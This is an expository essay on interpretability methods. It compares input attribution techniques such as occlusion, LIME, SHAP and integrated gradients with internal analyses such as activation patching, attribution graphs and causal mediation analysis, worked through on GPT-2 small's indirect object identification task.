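# Comparing input attributions with analyses of a model's internal mechanism

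## Two ways to explain one output

Input attribution and internal analysis are two families of methods for explaining why a neural network produced a particular output. An input attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a sentence, a field on a form, a pixel) a score for how much it contributed. An internal analysis attributes the output to parts inside the network. Researchers have mostly developed the two separately. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys input attribution at length and leaves mechanistic interpretability, the field to which most internal analysis belongs, largely outside its scope. People use both on the same kinds of model, so it makes sense to compare them. If an input attribution attributes the answer to one word, that word should have affected the answer through some route inside the network, and an internal analysis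 should find that route.

Both kinds of input attribution give each part of the input a score. Perturbation attribution changes the input and observes the output, without examining the model's internals. Gradient attribution computes the scores from derivatives or backward rules, which requires access to those internals.

### The prompt and the model

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the model on thousands of sentences with this structure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and they call the task indirect object identification.

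Any explanation needs a number to explain. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The usual number for this prompt is the logit difference

$$f(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{Mary}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{John}}(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. At zero the model rates the two names as equally likely. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, a value at which the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. Other numbers give a less flattering picture of the same model. Its mean probability for the right name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because a prompt there counts as solved only if the right name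 beats every other token.

The subtraction is useful because it cancels whatever raises the logits of both names equally, such as the model's tendency to expect some name at this point in the sentence. It doesn't cancel a bias toward one of the names. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours John over Mary by about 1 logit, roughly a third of the usual difference, regardless of the sentence. He recommends averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

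GPT-2 small is a transformer, and only a little of that architecture matters here. The prompt enters as fourteen tokens, thirteen words and a comma. Each token becomes a vector, and above each token's position runs a *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes its additions in two steps. First come the attention heads, which move information between positions: each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. Then comes an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time and whose hidden units are the model's neurons. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ at position $i$ computes

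$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the last position, the closing "to", into logits. To affect these logits, anything the model has computed about Mary and John must reach that position by then, and only attention heads can move it there.

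### Changing the input

The simplest perturbation attribution is occlusion. Take out one token, run the model again and record the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. Fifteen runs give a score for every token. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did an early version of this for text, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label once they had erased it. Scores can be negative. In the film review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", their sentiment classifier did better without "bonehead". Interestingly, the same paper also erased hidden units inside the network, so the two families were once closer than they now look.

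A language model has no setting for a missing word, so taking one out means choosing something to stand in for it, called the *baseline*. Deleting the John after the comma leaves "the store, gave a drink to", which is ungrammatical and shifts every later token by one place. A vector of zeros keeps the places but did not occur in training. "Alice" keeps the grammar but adds a third person to the story, while "Mary" reverses the right answer. These four choices can give four different scores for the same word, and none is a mistake, because each compares the prompt with a different alternative. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 published methods differ in only three choices: how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they condense the results into a score. For the third choice, occlusion scores each part by the effect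 of removing it alone. This assumes that single removals are enough, but when either of two words suffices for the answer, removing one changes nothing and both score zero.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. Describe each altered prompt by a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, one for each part kept or dropped. Draw many such vectors at random, run the model on the corresponding prompts $z$, and fit a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises

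$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ gives prompts closer to the original more influence. $D$ is a distance (cosine distance, for text), and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The coefficients $w$ are the scores, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps the result readable. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that distinguished atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to atheism or Christianity.

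LIME assumes that the model is close to linear around the prompt. Where this fails, there may be no faithful linear explanation, as the LIME paper acknowledges. The explanation also depends on how the prompt is divided into parts. LIME's version for text has one switch for each distinct word, so the two Johns would go on and off together. This prompt needs a separate switch for each token, because the John before the comma is a candidate for the answer and the John after it is the reason that candidate is wrong.

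SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Start from an empty prompt, add the tokens back one at a time in random order, and note how much the output moves when token $i$ arrives. The average over all orders is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

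Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, among scores that add up in this linear way, only these have all three of the following properties. The scores sum to the difference between the full output and the output with nothing present. A part that was absent to begin with gets zero. If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. LIME's distance weighting, chosen by rule of thumb, doesn't guarantee these properties. The paper derives the weighting that does, and the resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by the same kind of regression. Estimation is usually necessary because even this short prompt has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets of tokens.

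The formula does not define $v(S)$, so we still have to choose what stands in for the absent tokens. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the tokens that are present, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, and then assume that the inputs are independent so that it can be computed. The difference is large for text. Given the rest of the sentence, the gap after the comma would mostly hold John, Mary or a pronoun, but under independence it could hold any word, including "the" or "store". The two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and words in a sentence are not. Computing the Shapley value also requires the model's output on every combination of present and absent tokens, most of which are unlike any text the model has seen.

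So far the output has been one number from one run. A model that writes a paragraph gives a different paragraph each time, and people handle this in two ways. One is to keep the text $y$ that the model wrote and rescore it, $\phi_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) feeds each model its original response again and records the probability of every token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes in its comparison a method that overwrites a sentence of the prompt with end-of-text markers and measures the drop in the log-probability of the same answer.

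The other way is resampling. Choose a property $g$ of the output, such as whether it names Mary or how negative its tone is, generate many outputs from the original prompt and many from the altered one, and compare the averages:

$$\phi_i = E_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[g(y)] - E_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x_{\setminus i})}[g(y)].$$

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) shows why one sample is too few. GPT-2's replies to a request for a horrible short story about a dog varied widely in sentiment, and after a change to the prompt, very negative stories became rarer but did not disappear. Rescoring takes less computation but depends on one exact wording. If the altered prompt leads the model to give the same answer in other words, rescoring counts that as a loss, while resampling with a sensible $g$ does not. Both methods need a control because, as *Compared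 to What?* (2026) points out, models also react to edits that ought not to matter, such as a harmless rewording. A shift in the output is evidence about the edited part only if it exceeds the shift from harmless edits.

### Scores from gradients

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to each input. The basic score for an input is its gradient multiplied by its value. This score fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so the only input gets a score of zero.

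Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. For text, the $x_i$ are coordinates of the token vectors, so a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The paper suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline. Most points along the line are blends that don't correspond to any word. The paper also argued that its method was the only one to meet certain requirements. Others found counterexamples to this claim, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since supplied sets of requirements that only this method meets.

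Input attribution methods can give very different scores even when they share a baseline, as a toy function from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, the input that determines the minimum. The Shapley value assigns each input a half. Occlusion assigns each a full 1, because resetting either input to its baseline reduces the output to 0, so the scores add up to twice the change in output. All three calculations are correct, so a disagreement between an input attribution and an internal analysis may only reflect the researcher's choice of attribution method.

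Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. In its simplest form, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units that feed it in proportion to what each supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. Transformers need extra rules for attention and normalisation, and there are several competing sets. "Removing" an input here amounts to setting it to zero, because, as Lundberg and Lee note, the method implicitly compares every neuron with a reference activation of zero.

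Gradient attribution falls between the two families, and many published comparisons use it in place of one of them. How close it is to each family depends on the method. Integrated gradients needs the network's weights for its calculation, but it gives the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output on every input. Like occlusion, it therefore can't be used to distinguish between mechanisms that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can give such networks different scores. Its scores depend partly on the mechanism, but they still apply to input tokens and don't identify any component.

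### Patching activations

Activation patching is an intervention on the inside of the model. It needs a second prompt, the *counterfactual prompt*, which resembles the original apart from the detail under study. For the running example, take "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as two prompts and three forward passes:

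1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt $x'$ and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt $x$ (the clean run) and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component $c$ with the saved one, let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

The effect of the component is the change between the last two runs,

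$$\Delta_c = f(x) - f\big(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big).$$

Going by the averages above, $f$ would change from about +3.6 to about −3.6 if every activation came from the counterfactual run. A patch that only removes the information about who is who would bring $f$ to zero, which is half of that change, so a large effect does not by itself show that the component stores a name.

A component can only show up if its activation differs between the two prompts. Here both are English sentences with two names, one of them repeated, and the parts of the model that register those facts behave alike in both runs and stay invisible. That is deliberate, and it makes the choice of counterfactual prompt part of the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list alternatives for this task, adapted here to the running example:

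| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What patching can then trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the indirect object, with its position held fixed |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | where the model represents the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all components relevant to the task |

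Wang and colleagues used prompts of the last kind, which contain three unrelated names, to find the circuit of 26 attention heads that they say produces most of the behaviour.

Patching can also go the other way, inserting clean activations into the run on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the version above noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether the clean answer needs the component, while denoising tests whether the component is enough to restore that answer. If a third component fires only when components A and B both do, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one breaks nothing, so both would look unimportant.

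A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position. Nanda applied such patches across the layers and positions of GPT-2 small, using denoising on a near-identical pair of prompts. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name mattered, and after a transition around layers 7 and 8, only the last position did. Before any layer has run, swapping the residual stream at the "John" after the comma is the same as typing "Mary" there, which is occlusion with "Mary" as the baseline. Patching at later layers tracks the same difference through the network.

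The cost adds up, because every patch needs its own run. With 144 heads and fourteen positions there are 2,016 patches for heads alone. Attribution patching replaces them with a first-order estimate,

$$\Delta_c \approx \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{x},$$

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. (Nanda's own version runs in the denoising direction, with the gradient taken on the counterfactual prompt.) For GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda puts the saving for patches of this kind at about 30,000-fold. The estimate is decent for small activations such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones such as the residual stream, where the swap takes the model too far from the point where its gradient holds. He recommends it for finding candidates to check with real patches. The formula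 is gradient times distance from a baseline, the same recipe as on the input side, so it can fail in the same way where the function is flat. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant that borrows the cure from integrated gradients as well.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are convenient to patch but awkward to interpret, since each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Single neurons are often no better. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and smears each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $a$ from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

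$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with training that minimises $\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second penalises active entries. Each entry $z_k$ belongs to one direction in activation space, a *sparse feature*, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. By mid-2024, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the technique worked on models with billions of parameters.

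An autoencoder describes an activation without explaining how the model computed it. A *transcoder* goes a step further: it reads what enters an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, again by way of sparse features, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ the estimated MLP output,

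$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Swapping these estimates in for all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The copy is far from perfect. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which they had limited to ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

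To study a single prompt they therefore build a local version, which adds back the transcoder's errors and freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Its output on that prompt matches the original exactly, although Ameisen and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. What the freezing buys is linearity. The input to each feature, before its threshold, becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of node $s$ to node $t$ is

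$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times the total weight of all linear paths between the two. The *attribution graph* consists of these contributions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output; at the default settings it removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. An open-source package, *circuit-tracer*, automates the procedure and lets users set a feature to another value to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

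Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", running through features for saying the first letter of that word to a feature for saying "DAG". (The term is not settled. The graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* consist of input attribution scores and contain no internal features.)

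A graph of this kind starts from the input tokens and takes the attention patterns as given. The answer to the Mary prompt depends on which name the attention heads attend to, so it would be risky to read the graph as a more detailed input attribution. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods measure how much each of the fourteen tokens mattered to the preference for Mary over John. Researchers use patching and attribution graphs to find which heads, layers and features carried the influence of those tokens to the last position, where the model produces the name.

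## What it means for the two to agree

An input attribution for the Mary prompt produces fourteen scores, one for each token, while patching the model's attention heads on that prompt produces 144. The two lists have no entries in common, so nobody can correlate them directly, and saying they agree means little until someone specifies which numbers should match. Both kinds of method do exactly the same thing at one place in the network.

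### Replacing a token is patching its embedding

In GPT-2, the residual stream at position $i$ starts out as $x_i^0 = E(t_i) + P_i$, a vector for the token $t_i$ (its *embedding*) plus a vector for the position. The model has no other access to the prompt. If we type "Mary" over the second "John", one of the fourteen starting vectors changes, and it becomes the vector that patching would copy from the counterfactual prompt $x'$. So whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only at position $i$,

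$$f(x') = f\big(x \mid x_i^0 \leftarrow x_i^0(x')\big).$$

The left side of the equality is an occlusion run and the right side is a patched run, so perturbation attribution by replacement is patching at the input. LIME and SHAP repeatedly patch several embeddings at once and condense the results into scores. A vector of zeros is also a patch, though no real prompt could supply it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats input ablation and activation patching as separate questions about a model, but notes in passing that the embedding layer is part of the residual stream, which is enough for the equality to hold.

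Deleting a token breaks the equality, because the later tokens shift. Without the second John, "gave", "a", "drink" and "to" each get a different position vector, and the heads at those positions have one fewer position to attend to. No change to a single embedding in the fourteen-token run reproduces all these changes. Patching between the two prompts also stops making sense, because position 10 holds "John" in one and "gave" in the other. Researchers who patch therefore keep the prompts the same length. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap key words for related ones with the same number of tokens, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes any pair of prompts whose lengths differ. Many input attribution methods delete tokens, so their scores include the effect of the shift.

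The equality also holds only before the first layer. Once an attention head has copied information about the second John to another position, a patch at John's own position misses the copy. Given the transition that Nanda found around layers 7 and 8, a patch at the John position in layer 10 would have almost no effect, even though that token determines the answer. Patching all fourteen positions at layer 10 would recover the whole effect, since the later layers receive no other input. Patching one head captures only the part of the effect that passes through that head.

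### Total and path-specific effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, has names for these quantities. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The analysis separates the drug's own effect on recovery from its effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) replace the drug with a change to the prompt, and the aspirin with a neuron or an attention head.

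Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that", which a language model continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The *total effect* of the edit is the proportional change in this ratio, 92.6. To find the *indirect effect* through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it would have with "man". For the *direct effect* they do the opposite, typing "man" but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. With plain subtraction instead of ratios, and the sign convention used for patching so far, the three are

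$$\text{TE} = f(x) - f(x'), \qquad \text{IE}_c = f(x) - f\big(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big), \qquad \text{DE}_c = f(x) - f\big(x' \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x)\big).$$

The total effect of replacing one token is its occlusion score. A noising patch on component $c$ measures the indirect effect, which is *path-specific* because it counts only the influence that travels through $c$. This influence can still take several routes, since $c$ may feed many later components. Path patching narrows it further by letting the patched value reach only one chosen target. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely boosts or dampens A's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching distinguishes them.

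A toy model shows how much the total and path-specific effects can differ. Suppose heads A and B both copy token $x$, and the output is $y = 3A - 2B$. A copied token counts as 1 and a removed one as 0.

| Intervention | A | B | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| remove $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| patch A | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| patch B | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

All three effects are correct. The token has an effect of only 1 because B cancels most of what A adds. If we add a second token $z$, which a head C copies, then $y = 3A - 2B + 1.5C$. Input attribution ranks $z$ (1.5) above $x$ (1), but patching shows larger effects for both heads that read $x$ than for the head that reads $z$. Someone who expected the most important token to feed the most important head would report a disagreement, though both results are correct. Vig and colleagues found heads like B in GPT-2 small,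 where most heads contributed little to the gender effect and many reduced it.

In the toy model the path-specific effects add up to the total, $3 - 2 = 1$, because $y$ is linear in the heads. If the output were $y = AB$, removing $x$ would cost 1 and patching either head would also cost 1, which makes 2. The same problem affects the split between direct and indirect effects. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that, with the indirect effect of Vig and colleagues, the two parts are certain to sum to the total only in a linear model. It measures the indirect effect on the altered prompt instead, by restoring the component's original value there:

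$$\text{TE} = \text{DE}_c + \Big[f\big(x' \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) - f(x')\Big].$$

This holds for any model because the middle term cancels. The bracketed term is a denoising patch. For $y = AB$ it equals 0, while the noising patch of the same head equals 1.

The identity covers one component against everything else. It doesn't guarantee that the effects of many components add up, and when components are redundant, the sum of their separate effects can be badly wrong. The size of this error has to be measured case by case. Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the separate head effects with the effect of intervening on all heads at once, and the two differed by at most 11.3%, so the toy model's arithmetic was a fair guide in that case.

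### Three ways to compare

One option is to trace the internal scores back to the tokens by working out how much of each component's effect comes from each token, then adding up each token's share over all the components. In the toy model, $x$ gets +3 through A and −2 through B, which add up to its occlusion score of 1. The shares need to keep their signs in the sum, because adding absolute values would give $x$ a score of 5.

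Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that illustrates the tracing. It completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt replaces both words at random, patching finds the head and the neuron but can't show which word each of them depends on. Replacing only one word at a time can show this, as can path patching from one word's embedding to one component. Real circuits have far more paths, and adding up the contributions assumes that they are roughly additive. Attribution graphs have this kind of tracing built in, except for a token's influence through redirecting attention.

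The comparison can also start from the input and follow a change into the components. The altered prompt from the perturbation attribution then also serves as the counterfactual prompt for patching, as in the nurse example. Both sides share a baseline, so the result breaks one total effect down by component. Many activations change without affecting the prediction, so listing the changes is not enough. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* describes attribution patching as a search for neurons whose activations differ between the prompts in a way the model's prediction is sensitive to. Because both sides use the same baseline, this approach can't reveal that the baseline was badly chosen.

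A third way uses both sets of scores as they are, with no conversion from heads to tokens, to predict the result of an intervention that neither method has used. If $x$ and $z$ are removed together in the toy model, the token scores predict a drop of $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$, the head scores predict $3 - 2 + 1.5 = 2.5$, and running the model shows whether they are right. When the predictions differ, the outcome shows which was closer. This only works for interventions that both methods can make predictions about, and token scores can't predict the effect of setting B to zero. In practice the new intervention will usually be another edit to the prompt. The internal analysis has to be complete enough to predict that edit's effect, which a list of the ten most important heads is not.

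### What has to match first

A difference between the scores counts as disagreement only if both analyses use the same output metric, baseline, units and prompts. For input attribution alone, Sarpong and Commey similarly want studies to report choices such as the baseline and the range of altered inputs that the method samples, because the scores have meaning only relative to those choices.

Zhang and Nanda show how much activation patching results depend on the metric and the baseline. They tried to rediscover the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. Two of these heads lower the score of the right name. Patching with a replaced name found both when the metric was the logit difference, but only one when it was the probability of the right name. With the metric fixed, adding random noise to the name's embedding instead of replacing the name made a different set of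 heads stand out. One head that helps with the task appeared to harm it, perhaps because the noise produces inputs unlike anything the model has seen. For factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. Since the same method can give such different results, a SHAP score computed on probabilities with a mask token can't count as contradicting a patching result computed on logit differences with a replaced name.

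Whether the two appear to agree can depend on the units used in each analysis. A word may span several tokens, so one occlusion score may correspond to several patches. The choice of unit inside the model also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how much of each circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's circuits. The median was 88.6% when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. An input attribution that is stable across prompts would appear to match the first analysis and contradict the second, though both describe the same models doing the same tasks.

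An input attribution usually explains one prompt, while a circuit usually averages over many, so a comparison should average both or neither. Patching also misses whatever the two prompts it compares have in common. With Heimersheim and Nanda's pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", occlusion might well give "leader" a high score, but no component in the patching results would correspond to it. Comparing all the tokens fairly requires a counterfactual prompt for each token, with only that token changed.

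### Measures, chance levels and noise ceilings

Even with everything matched, the raw values are hard to compare. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them thought that the scores of different attribution methods were not directly comparable. What they looked at was which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. The study turned these habits into measures, which also work for a comparison with internal scores that someone has traced back to tokens:

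- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the correlation between the two orderings. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring items that the two lists have in common. For circuits, people often use the Jaccard index instead, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$.
- Sign agreement is the share of items that both methods score in the same direction. Krishna and colleagues count only items that are in both top-$k$ lists.

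Each measure of agreement leaves something out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching, both internal methods, on models that control robots. For one model, the Spearman correlation was about 2.5 times as high in one version of the comparison as in another, while the Pearson correlation was nearly the same in both. Attribution patching ranked the layers more accurately in the first version, but its estimates of the effect sizes were still wrong. For one type of edit, it predicted a larger positive effect than for any other, but the measured effect was negative.

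These measures are hard to interpret without a *chance level*, the value that unrelated scores would give. For their data on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues measured the overlap in the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, and no two rankings can share less than 60%. For sign agreement, if four fifths of the scores on each side are positive, unrelated signs match 68% of the time. The rank correlation between unrelated lists is zero on average, but for a single prompt of fourteen tokens its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.28$, so a value of 0.3 is weak evidence of agreement.

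Random shuffling can also set the chance level too low, since some parts matter for almost every task. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, mostly because they shared MLP blocks. Similarly, both methods may give low scores to commas and articles in the input, whatever the task. A stricter chance level would be the agreement between the input attribution for one prompt and the internal analysis of another. Li and Subramani take a similar precaution when they remove a circuit to test its importance, comparing the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

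The *noise ceiling*, at the other end, is the highest agreement one could expect given how much each method varies when repeated. If two methods measure the same thing, but the first correlates at 0.8 with a repeat of itself and the second at 0.5, the correlation between them will be around $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$. Repeating each method also gives the ceiling for overlap and sign agreement. A little noise is enough to reverse the sign of a score near zero.

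Internal analyses may be too unstable for input attributions to agree with them closely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task and found that the effects varied widely between prompts. They also reran the search for a circuit on 100 resamples of the prompts, and the resulting circuits were unstable. They recommend that researchers routinely report this instability.

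Changing the method lowers agreement further. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same prompts with two gradient-based estimates of patching. One averages gradients along the line between the two prompts, and the other uses relevance propagation. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.36, and the Jaccard overlap between their circuits for the same task was 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits for different tasks under the first method. No input attribution could therefore match both estimates well, although this is not strictly a noise ceiling because the estimates differ in more than noise. Input attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation between methods in the experiments of Krishna and colleagues below 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 between an input attribution and an internal analysis could therefore be close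 to the best result available, and it would be a mistake to call it poor without measuring the ceiling.

### Does a shared technique make the scores comparable?

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, makes the strongest case for treating the two families as one. It argues that methods for attributing behaviour to inputs, to training data and to components differ mainly in perspective and share the techniques of perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. It classifies methods by technique, which puts occlusion in the same group as activation patching. SHAP's counterpart is Neuron Shapley, which computes Shapley values for neurons, and LIME's is COAR, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing sets of components.

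This is right as a claim about technique, and in one case, replacing a token, the techniques are identical. Zhang and colleagues hope that unification will help methods and ideas spread between the fields, which seems plausible. But sharing a technique doesn't make the scores comparable. In the toy model, setting the token to its baseline and recording the drop gives 1, while doing the same to each head gives 3 and −2. Shapley values give the same three numbers. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to find out when the different kinds of attribution support or contradict one another.

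*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) presents a gradient method that scores both tokens and components with the formula $(x - \tilde x)\cdot\alpha$, where $\tilde x$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ a modified gradient. The baseline is the embedding of a space for tokens and the layer's average activation for components. These choices are reasonable for testing each set of scores against rival methods of the same kind, which was the paper's purpose, but a comparison of the token scores with the component scores would fail the baseline condition.

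When the baselines match, Shapley values for components add up to the same total as Shapley values for tokens, provided that the components carry everything that passes from input to output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) derives a related result for integrated gradients. When the method is applied to a hidden layer, with the activations from a counterfactual prompt as the baseline, its scores sum to the effect of patching that layer. These results are useful for checking a calculation, but they don't constrain how the total divides among individual tokens or heads.

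Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a more detailed one, may be a better candidate for common ground. Geiger and colleagues express both families of methods in it. Running the model on a prompt counts as an intervention on its input variables. LIME is then a causal model with two variables, input and output, and its quality depends on how well it predicts the outputs for nearby inputs. Mediation analysis adds a variable in between, and if the input affects the output only through that variable, the indirect effect equals the total effect. The theory also allows for degrees of faithfulness, which depend on the interventions tested, the similarity measure and the method of averaging the results, so it provides a formal setting in which both methods can predict the effect of the same new intervention.

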